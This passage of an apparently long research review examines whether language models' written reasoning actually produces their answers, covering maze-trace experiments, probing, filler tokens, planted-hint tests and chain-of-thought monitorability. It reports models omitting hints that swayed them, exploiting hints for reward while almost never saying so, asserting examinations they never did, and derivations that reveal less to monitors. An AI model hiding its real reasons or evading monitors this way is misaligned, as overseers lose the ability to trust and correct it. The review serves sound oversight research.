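One model, with about 380 million parameters, trained on 500,000 mazes without loops, each with a valid trace and a correct route. On new mazes of the same kind, it found a correct route 79.9 percent of the time, and 97.7 percent of those routes came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained a model on 50,000 mazes for which A* needs between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, and tested it on shorter and longer problems. Multiplying their percentages gives these shares of all responses:

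| Length of the A* trace in tokens | Correct route, valid trace | Correct route, invalid trace | Wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 | 60% | 8% | 32% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

On the longest problems, almost half of the correct routes followed an invalid trace, although the model had trained only on valid ones.

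Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace doesn't reliably predict a correct route, because some correct routes come with invalid traces. But this comparison leaves out the wrong routes. A rough estimate from their error counts for the first model, across the five kinds of maze they tested, is that traces were valid for about 95 percent of correct routes and only 2 or 3 percent of wrong ones, so validity predicted success well. Part of this gap follows from the definition of validity, since the checker rejects any trace that doesn't match the model's route. But even if all the mismatched traces counted as valid, the figure for wrong routes would be no more than about 18 percent.

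A strong association between valid traces and correct routes doesn't show that the route causally depends on the trace, because an easy maze could make both more likely. Mismatches between the trace and the route are more direct evidence. In 8.2 percent of responses, the model followed the rules of A* to the goal and then gave a route that its trace did not lead to.

### Traces from the wrong maze

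Valmeekam and colleagues next shuffled the traces in the training data, so that each maze came with its own correct route but with a trace from another maze. The table shows how often the resulting models found a correct route:

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Matching traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
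| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same kind | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as the models trained on matching traces, or much better. For mazes with random walls, their advantage held when the team repeated the training with another random starting point and another shuffle.

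A swapped trace contains no information about the maze it is paired with, so these models can't have learned to read a route from it. The result does not explain why such traces help. The extra tokens may let the network do more computation before it answers. Or learning to predict traces may teach it how cells and coordinates relate, which would help it find routes even if it wrote no trace. Deleting the trace at test time would help distinguish these explanations.

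The result also doesn't show that a model trained on matching traces ignores them, since two models can reach similar accuracy by different means. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100 percent. They take this to mean that consistency matters more than correct content. But the initial fall also suggests that models trained on matching traces use the content, because otherwise a few irrelevant traces should do little harm.

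Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the traces. After training with GRPO, the model trained on matching traces from mazes with random walls found correct routes 89.1 percent of the time, up from 56.2 percent, but the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The model trained on mazes without loops also became more accurate, and its trace validity stayed at around 98 percent.

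The results from a pretrained model were quite different. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, using traces in structured English:

| Fine-tuning data | Same kind | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Routes with matching traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Routes with swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

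The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because fine-tuning on swapped traces greatly improved the model's performance. But fine-tuning on routes alone improved it more, so the swapped traces added nothing. Matching traces beat swapped ones on every kind of maze, and on the first two kinds every correct route came with a valid trace. The benefit of irrelevant traces may therefore be specific to models with no other training, which would make it a poor guide to large pretrained models.

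In *Position* (2025), the same group argues more generally against treating intermediate tokens as thinking. *Beyond Semantics* makes the narrower claim that such tokens can have a meaning for human readers but don't need one to be useful.

### What a model works out before it writes

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network instead. They generated school-style math problems in which each quantity depends on others, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom. The sentences come in random order, and many of the quantities are irrelevant to the question. If X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y, the shortest solution computes X and then Y, without computing E. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small.

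They trained a 12-layer model from scratch on such problems, each paired with its shortest solution. A program counted a solution as correct only if every calculation, the order of the steps and the answer were right. The model solved 99 percent of problems with 15 operations, the most it had seen in training, and 78 percent of problems with 23. It almost never computed an unnecessary quantity, which suggests that it selects the steps before it writes them.

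To test this, Ye and colleagues used *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activations. They trained probes for six facts:

- whether a quantity is necessary for the answer
- whether one quantity depends on another
- whether the model has already computed a quantity
- what value it has
- whether the model could compute it next
- whether it is both necessary and ready to compute next

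Before the model wrote its first step, a probe identified which quantities were necessary with 99.8 percent accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7 percent on those with 23. When the question came at the end, another probe identified which quantities depended on which before the question appeared, with about 99 percent accuracy. Always guessing "no" would have been 83 percent accurate.

The probes also predicted some of the model's mistakes. In one test on unfamiliar questions, the model's otherwise correct solutions included 332 unnecessary quantities, and the probe had wrongly marked 227 of them as necessary before the model wrote anything. So at least some unnecessary steps come from a faulty plan rather than chance in choosing the next token.

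This evidence concerns the model's plan, not the numbers it calculates. The correct label for the value probe is "not yet computed" until the model has written a quantity's value, so the probe can't be used to tell whether the network already contains that value. A model could plan all its steps in advance and still need each written number to calculate the next. The results of Ye and colleagues are therefore compatible with a strong causal dependence of the answer on the written steps, and they don't contradict the maze experiments, which measured something else.

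A high probe score shows that a simple classifier can extract some information from the activations, but the classifier may be computing part of that information itself. Ye and colleagues guarded against this by training the same probes on a network with random parameters, and those probes did much worse. The network may also contain information that it never uses. For example, the probes were able to read dependencies between quantities that had no bearing on the answer.

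Showing that a network uses a piece of information requires an intervention. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) describes a common method called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a problem and on a slightly altered version, then copies the activation at one layer and position from the altered run into the original run. If the correct answer becomes much less likely, the network was using what that activation represents. Patching tests the internal computation. To test whether the written steps affect the answer, the researcher has to alter a step in the text. If an intervention has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

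### When models use their steps and when they skip them

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B to do long multiplication with every digit and carry written out. They then replaced one number in the model's working, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7, and its result went from 59,451 to 59,471, as the new carry implies.

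When the team changed a written step in multiplication, the answer often changed to match. This happened more often in a second task, finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. Failures in multiplication came most often from shortcuts. For example, when multiplying 7,967 by 1, the model copied the number and ignored a carry that the team had changed from 0 to 9. Within a single derivation, the model can therefore rely on the steps that save it work and ignore those it doesn't need.

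Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how training data produces this difference. They trained three-layer models from scratch on short chains such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

where arithmetic modulo 97 turns −1 into 96. If every chain in the training data is correct, a model can predict the answer equally well from the middle step or from the original expression. The models nevertheless learned to use the middle step. Wang, Alazali and Zhong suggest that this is because one operation is easier to learn than two.

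They then replaced the new number in some of the middle steps with a random one but left the final answer unchanged. The models continued to use what they had written when the share of corrupted steps was below a certain level, but above it they increasingly ignored the step and worked from the original expression. With corruption in 10 percent of the steps and 1 percent of the expressions, a model first relied on the step, then became uncertain whenever the step and the expression disagreed, and finally ignored the step as training continued.

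When the original expression was harder to evaluate directly, it took more corruption before the models began to skip the step. This fits the multiplication shortcuts, since skipping a step is less useful when the step makes the answer much easier to compute.

A filter that checks final answers, such as the one Qin and colleagues used, can let through worked solutions with flawed steps. These solutions resemble the corrupted chains, so pretraining on them might teach a model to reach answers without relying on its steps. The comparison is limited because the corrupted numbers were random and the models could solve the whole problem without the middle step. In a real solution, the error may be in a side remark, and the problem may be too hard to solve without the other steps.

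Wang, Alazali and Zhong's main intervention measure is also limited. It counts how often the answer stays the same after a step is changed, so it doesn't distinguish answers that change as the new step implies from answers that change arbitrarily. They also report that answers stayed the same less often on problems with an easy shortcut and interpret this as weaker dependence on the steps, but by their own definition it would mean stronger dependence.

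*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a related test on post-trained models. The test gave two versions of a model each other's reasoning, which clearly affected their output. Both versions responded in much the same way, so the test did not detect an effect of later training on how the model uses written steps.

### The argument from necessity

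A theoretical argument suggests that for some problems, the written tokens must contribute to the answer:

1. A transformer does a bounded amount of serial computation for each token it produces.
2. Some problems need more serial computation than that.
3. So if a model solves such a problem, its written tokens must carry part of the computation.

The first premise follows from the design of the network. In a single pass, each layer can use only results from lower layers, at the same or earlier positions. The fixed number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before. Each token the model writes enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so the sequence can continue.

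*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) summarises formal results showing that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, while one that first writes a long enough chain of thought can solve problems outside it. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderately growing size can solve.

The second premise is plausible but less certain. Standard examples of problems thought to lie outside TC⁰ are combining a long list of rearrangements, such as swaps among five cups, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. This classification is widely believed but unproven. The claim also concerns problems whose length can grow without limit, so a large model might still track 20 swaps without writing anything. The theory does not give the length at which a particular model has to start writing.

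Experiments show that depth matters. Ye and colleagues found that a 4-layer network with 1,920 dimensions did worse on their problems than a 20-layer network with 576. In the deeper network, probes could identify necessary quantities from the early layers if they were close to the question, but only from later layers if they were many dependencies away. Ye and colleagues note that the model would need less depth if it also wrote out its planning.

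The conclusion follows only if the model solves the problem in general. It might instead rely on memorised cases or on rules of thumb that work for most examples. The computation also need not take place in the part that looks like reasoning. The model writes a route through a maze one move at a time, so the models trained on swapped traces could have done serial work while writing the route, even though the trace before it was irrelevant.

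### Filler tokens and apparent meaning

Even if the argument holds, the computation the tokens carry may not be the one a person reads in them. Pfau and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots, known as *filler tokens*. In their main task, the model gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For 10, 73 and 27, the first digits and the second digits each add up to 10, so the answer is yes.

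With 12 strings, a small model reached 100 percent accuracy when it had dots before the answer. A model trained to answer immediately stayed at 66 percent, close to guessing, despite five times as much training. The network can use the dots because it computes at every position, whatever the token. It can combine a pair of strings at one dot, use the next layer to look for a third string that completes the sum, and check at the final position whether any dot yielded a match. None of this work appears in the text, so a checker that reads the tokens cannot evaluate it.

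To confirm that the dots mattered, Pfau and colleagues froze the trained network except for its final attention layer, which they retrained with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98 percent when 60 percent of the dots were available. On an easier version of the task that needs no filler, 2 percent of the dots were enough.

Whether a model learned to use the dots depended on its training data. Half of the successful model's training examples had dots, and the other half had written chains of thought in which each sum was independent of the others. A model trained only on examples with dots stayed at around 71 percent accuracy on a longer version of the task, no better than answering immediately. When later steps in the written chains depended on earlier results, models failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. The structure of written derivations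 in training data can therefore affect what a model learns to compute without writing it down.

Pfau and colleagues noted that commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did not benefit from filler tokens, but some later models do. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 counting tokens raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3 to 35.6 percent on a task that requires recalling two facts and adding them. DeepSeek V3 improved from 21.1 to 24.1 percent with 50 dots. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, which is consistent with the network using those positions to process the question.

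But dots cannot replace a long chain of dependent steps. They are the same for every problem, so they can't pass an intermediate result back to the bottom layer. They let the network do more calculations in parallel without lengthening the longest chain of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with a moderate number of filler tokens remains in TC⁰. For problems outside TC⁰, the tokens have to vary with the computation and carry information from one pass to the next.

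That information could still be in a form a reader would misunderstand. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes tokens that store the state of a computation from the same tokens read as English text. In principle, a model could record the order of the cups through its choice of synonyms in a fluent paragraph about them. Zhu and colleagues showed that the usual form is not essential by replacing the written digits and carries in multiplication with special vectors that represented the same numbers, which barely changed accuracy. Within one derivation, some tokens can also store results while others act as filler for calculations the text doesn't mention.

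Testing whether a model uses its written steps as a reader would understand them requires altering the steps and comparing the new answer with what their ordinary meaning implies. In the multiplication of 8,493 by 7, raising the carry by 2 raised the tens digit by 2, so the model was using the carry token as the number it appears to be.

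## Tests of whether large models' stated reasoning is the reasoning they used

The models in the maze experiments had a known procedure to follow, so a program could find exactly where a trace departed from it. Researchers have no such standard for a finished commercial model, and usually no list of its training data either. They test its derivations in four main ways:

| Test | What the researcher does | What the test can miss |
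|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds a suggested answer to the prompt and, if the model adopts it, checks whether the derivation mentions it | Every influence other than the planted one |
| Alteration | Cuts, replaces or corrupts the derivation to see whether the answer changes | Steps the model used but could also do without |
| Prediction | Shows a reader the derivation and asks how the model will answer a related question | Differences between procedures that give the same answers |
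| Internal tracing | Measures and changes activations inside the network | Computation spread over too many parts to isolate |

### Planted hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the first method to Turpin and colleagues. They showed in 2023 that features of a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could systematically change a model's answers without being mentioned in its stated reasoning.

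Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known of these tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions and checked whether models acknowledged a hint when it influenced their answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Reinforcement learning on final answers improved the rates only modestly before they levelled off. When models learned through this training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

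Young repeated the design on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's stated reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

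DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge applied a broader criterion. The criterion clearly matters, because Young also used a second method that searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
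|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the most acknowledged hint when measured by keyword search, but among the least acknowledged when Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the derivation depended on the hint. The keyword search accepts any phrase like "the professor said", even if the derivation credits the answer to something else.

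Some of the switches may also be due to chance, because a model can give different answers on two runs of the same question. A chance switch to the hinted option is counted as influenced by the hint, even though the model would be right not to mention the hint. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so the data can't show how often this happened.

A keyword search also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final replies. Young thinks this suggests that models suppress mentions of the hint in their replies. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, which doesn't require giving reasons. The gap still matters to users who see only the reply.

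### Is an omission unfaithful?

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' derivations short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them. They found that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. Like altering the carries in the multiplication experiments, these changes measure how much the answer causally depends on the derivation. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in a large model, because the model may have corrected the inserted mistake.

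In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use tests of this kind to defend derivations that don't mention a hint. They argue that such a derivation may be incomplete but still faithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a large network. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions that require combining several facts, and at least 80 percent of the derivations failed the hint test.

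They then replaced each failed derivation with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases, and in one setting in 60 percent, so those derivations had affected the answer. In another test they trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether its immediate answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the derivations they could test contained a step that affected the answer. The two tests gave different results for Google's Gemma model, which was more sensitive to the dots and less sensitive to forgetting.

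Their most informative test separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and derivation c, and let x′ and c′ be the prompt with the hint and the derivation the model writes for it. Then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c).

Suppose the hinted answer has probability 0.10 without the hint, 0.25 if the researcher adds the hint but keeps the derivation written without it, and 0.40 if the researcher leaves the hint out but inserts the derivation written with it. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so the hint influences the answer more through the derivation than on its own.

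For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on every dataset, even though the derivations didn't mention the hint. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect. Tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, gave broadly similar results, although the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect in one of them.

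I don't think this defence covers every use of a derivation. It shows that a derivation can contribute to the answer even when it doesn't mention a hint. But if a professor's opinion leads a model to argue for option C on other grounds, the argument may well produce the answer and still mislead the reader about why the model chose it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many derivations for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, at least one of Gemma's 16 derivations did so for close to 90 percent of questions. They see this as evidence that single derivations are incomplete for lack of space. But a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint in each independent attempt would produce about the same result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and someone who read a single derivation would then miss the hint most of the time. Lack of space also fits poorly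 with Anthropic's finding that derivations omitting the hint were longer. The judge that looked for mentions was inaccurate, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent, although the dots and forgetting tests gave similar results on derivations that contained no words from the hint.

### Unmarked shortcuts in competition mathematics

Hint tests measure how a model responds to an artificial prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful derivations on ordinary questions, including problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. The study used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. It tested six models, with one "thinking" model (trained to write a long derivation before it replies) and one ordinary model from each of three developers.

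The researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and had a language model pick out the steps that the stated argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes/no questions about each of these steps, such as whether it made an obviously invalid deduction. The researchers manually reviewed every solution that met all eight criteria.

In one problem, the task is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which make the left side 14, and this is not four times a square. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but its derivation contains no such examination. A proof needs a divisibility argument that covers all values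 of a, b and c.

Thinking models solved more problems and took fewer such shortcuts. DeepSeek-R1 solved 172 of the 215 problems, compared with 81 for DeepSeek's ordinary model, and Claude solved 114 with extended thinking and 69 without. The share of correct solutions with an unmarked shortcut was 17.1 percentage points lower for thinking models, or 18.7 points lower when a newer Claude model did the judging. Shortcuts also recurred on the same problems, appearing in 65 percent of new solutions to problems that had already produced one, compared with a baseline of 18.8 percent.

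These solutions are invalid, but it is less certain that they are unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the strongest models call the same steps illogical when asked about them in a new conversation. This shows that a model can identify the fault when prompted, but it does not show that the model computed the answer in some other way while writing. The model may have guessed from a single failed example, in which case the derivation describes what happened fairly well and only the claim of a careful examination is false. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also combines validity and faithfulness, since it counts breaks in a derivation's logical continuity as a form of unfaithfulness.

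The same study tested factual comparisons by asking each question in both directions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no, citing India's location in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the Salar is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the printed example, the stated reason was that "south of" means little for places so far apart. Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 such pairs and flagged those where a model kept giving the same answer to both versions and that answer matched a wider bias towards yes or no. The share of pairs flagged ranged from 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget to 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

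In the median model, 52 percent of the flagged pairs involved only a change in the stated facts, such as a film's release date. Some of these could have occurred because the model recalled different facts for each wording. The mathematical and factual rates can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of correct solutions and the second is a share of question pairs. Thinking models generally did better on both.

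### Predicting behaviour from a derivation

If a model explains that it multiplied 3 by 12 and subtracted 5, a reader can predict that it will answer 43 when there are four boxes. Researchers call this property simulatability. They usually have another language model make the prediction, with and without the derivation. If a₀ is its accuracy without the derivation and a₁ its accuracy with it, the gain is

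(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

so a rise from 70 to 80 percent accuracy is a gain of one third.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes training that rewarded models for derivations that helped a monitor predict their answers to related questions. When the related question differed only by a planted hint, the training improved the monitor's score by 35 points. When another model wrote more general variations, such as asking for the least instead of the most, prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points. A model can therefore learn to report hints much better without its derivations becoming much more informative about anything else. The improvement also did not carry over to hints against an answer rather than for one.

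Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied the effects of training models to write less. They trained three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three methods that limit or penalise length. They measured the effects on seven other tasks, most of which involve predicting an outcome, such as a diagnosis, from a description of a person.

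The gain from reading the derivation fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In Olmo 3 7B, one method shortened derivations by around 70 percent and cut the gain from 38.4 to about 21 percent. But another method shortened Qwen3-8B's derivations by 65 percent and raised the gain from 29.8 to 33.1 percent. Changes in the gain followed changes in the model's consistency much more closely than changes in derivation length.

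Before the training, Olmo predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for only 1 percent of the rest, and glucose was the deciding factor in its derivations. After one version of the training, it predicted diabetes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose, although prediabetic glucose was still the main risk factor in its derivations. The gain fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent. Readers can't use a derivation to predict a model's answer if that answer varies from one attempt to the next, so this test treats inconsistency as a loss of faithfulness.

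The derivations were least useful when the change in the question altered the model's answer, which is when a reader would most need them. In those cases, the original derivations lowered prediction accuracy by 2 to 3 points, even before the length training. In one example, the model dismissed a patient's genetic risk in its derivation, but reversed its answer when the question gave a higher genetic risk.

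Prediction tests have an additional weakness in mathematics. If a model reliably gets the right answer, a reader can predict that answer by solving the problem, regardless of the model's stated derivation. Two models that add numbers in entirely different ways will also give the same sums, so a reader could distinguish them only by examining the networks' internals.

### How a model adds

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified internal features that represent concepts, mapped how these features influence one another on a given prompt, and checked the map by changing some of the features. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes one such check. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas before it answered Austin.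 When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento.

Researchers found that a model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the total, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which 6 + 9 makes 15 and the 1 is carried.

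The description is valid arithmetic, but it does not match how the model computed the answer. The model gave it after answering and had written no steps beforehand. The result therefore shows that a model can describe its own arithmetic wrongly, not that it would answer without using a carry it had written down.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. If that is right, more worked solutions in pretraining could improve a model's explanations without changing how it calculates when it answers immediately. Testing this would require tracing the calculations of models trained on different mixtures of data.

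In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude wrote its steps before its answer. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, it had first settled on the number the calculation should produce and then found steps that led to it.

Other studies find that models add in ways people would not describe. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, conclude that the models they tested look only one digit ahead for a carry. Looking one digit ahead is not enough for 147 + 255, where the tens add up to 9, so whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4 depends on the units, two places away. IAIFI, an institute for research on AI and physics, describes work at MIT in which language models represented numbers as points on a helix and added them in that form. These accounts describe different models, at different levels of the computation, so they need not conflict.

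Tracing gives more direct evidence than the other three tests, but it requires access to the model's internals. The published examples cover only selected prompts, and a trace of one addition doesn't show how the same model works through a page of algebra.

### Monitoring as a separate goal

A model's derivation may tell an overseer enough if it reveals a particular problem, such as reliance on a leaked answer, even if it isn't a full account of the model's computation. Researchers call this *monitorability*, and it depends on the monitor as well as the derivation.

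Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to measure monitorability in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). In the version that Lewis-Lim and colleagues adopted, the researcher changes the prompt and tests whether a monitor that reads only the derivation can tell when the change affected the answer. In simplified form, the score is the share of real influences the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that achieves 90 percent on the first and 80 percent on the second scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores 0. The full measure also corrects for answers that would have matched the hint anyway, which Young's count did not.

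By this measure, training for shorter derivations did less harm. When the prompt revealed what a user wanted to hear, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08. When a medical question included a claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis, scores usually fell by 0.1 or less, but the tightest length limit lowered them by more than 0.2 in all three models. Under that limit, the monitor classified 40 percent of Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the suggested answer as ignoring the claim, up from 6 percent. All the training problems were mathematical, so changing how a model writes out mathematics can affect how well people can oversee it in medicine.

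Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared a factual task with a code task in which models looked for security flaws in programs. In the code task, removing a direction in a model's activations that tracked whether the derivation identified a flaw changed 15 of 59 verdicts. Removing random directions changed 5 to 11, so the result is only modest evidence that the stated step was connected to the answer.

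A jury of three language models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the program, the derivation, the model's answer and a reference answer, but it matched the human label for only 42 percent of the main model's analyses. Always choosing "correct" would have matched 53 percent. In one case the jury accepted a false claim that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow. They would not, because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. The jury only read the code and did not run the program on such a string, which would have tested the claim.

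In the factual task, an authority suggested an answer, and a monitor identified every case in a small set where the suggestion had changed the model's answer. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so the derivation added nothing measurable. Seven attempts to isolate the internal mechanism failed. The jury had to judge technical correctness, while the monitor in the factual task only had to detect a change, so the difference in their results doesn't show that derivations about code are harder to monitor.

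OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports a substantial decrease in monitorability from earlier models. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs alone can't explain the difference.

*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card's definition of monitorability as the extent to which the derivation contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Monitorability in this sense is narrower than faithfulness, and measuring it doesn't show whether Astra's mathematical steps produce its answers. The tests covered both ordinary conditions and conditions that encouraged the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from the conditions that encouraged it. It also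 says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, and that preserving monitorability remains a core goal.

An internal version of Astra also wrote the Lean proofs that OpenAI published in August. So a model family can become very good at writing proofs that a kernel accepts while its derivations reveal less about its behaviour.

The cause of the decrease is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. This allows more serial computation before each token, so the model depends less on writing down intermediate results. But the experts who warned about the technique in Fortune's report worried more about other companies taking it further than about its effect on Astra.

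### What comparisons between models leave uncontrolled

None of these studies varied the pretraining mixture, and studies that did vary it did not test whether a model's stated reasoning was the reasoning it used. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares nine mixtures with 25, 35 or 45 percent code, but reports accuracy. In models with 1 billion parameters, more code correlated with lower accuracy on one test of whether a sentence follows from another (−0.68) and weakly with higher accuracy on a second such test (0.25). Huang and colleagues varied the share of worked solutions from 0 to 100 percent and reported the loss on reference solutions.

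Comparisons between finished models can't fill the gap, because models with different mixtures also differ in other ways. Three pairs from Young's study illustrate the problem:

| Models | Hints acknowledged | What the models share | What else may explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B | 81.0% and 56.3% | Size | Pretraining data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
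| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and OLMo-3-7B-Think | 81.0% and 56.9% | Developer | Size and version |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% and 74.8% | Developer and active parameters | Version and later training |

Young concludes that training method and model family predict acknowledgement better than size does. Size alone predicts it poorly, but six of the nine families have only one model in the data, so the data can't separate the effects of a family's pretraining mixture from those of its fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

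Training after pretraining can also have large effects. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Olmo on about 2,000 mathematics problems, which roughly halved the predictive value of its derivations with no change to its pretraining data. A difference of that size between two model families could easily hide any effect of their pretraining mixtures.

Arcuschin and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been pretrained, gave systematically contradictory answers on 3.25 percent of the reversed question pairs, compared with 2.09 percent for its fine-tuned counterpart, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. This kind of unfaithfulness can therefore appear before any fine-tuning, but a comparison based on one pretraining corpus can't show whether more code or mathematics would change how common it is.

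## Whether the gains carry over to subjects without a checker

No interpreter or proof kernel can check an argument about a contract, a diagnosis or the causes of a war. If a model that trained on more code or mathematics also did better in these subjects, any of three things might have carried over:

- *accuracy*, if the model reaches the right answer more often
- *explicitness*, if it writes out facts, rules and inferences that it would otherwise leave out
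- *validity*, if more of the steps it writes follow from what precedes them

A model's accuracy, its tendency to write out steps and the validity of those steps can each change without the others. A model that remembers more cases may pick the right verdict more often without writing any steps, and a model that has learned to lay out its answers like worked solutions may still make bad inferences. Most of the evidence is about accuracy, usually on multiple-choice questions.

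### Numbered steps around a disputed premise

Suppose a model writes this argument about a consumer's rights:

> 1. A buyer may return faulty goods within a reasonable time of delivery, but not later.
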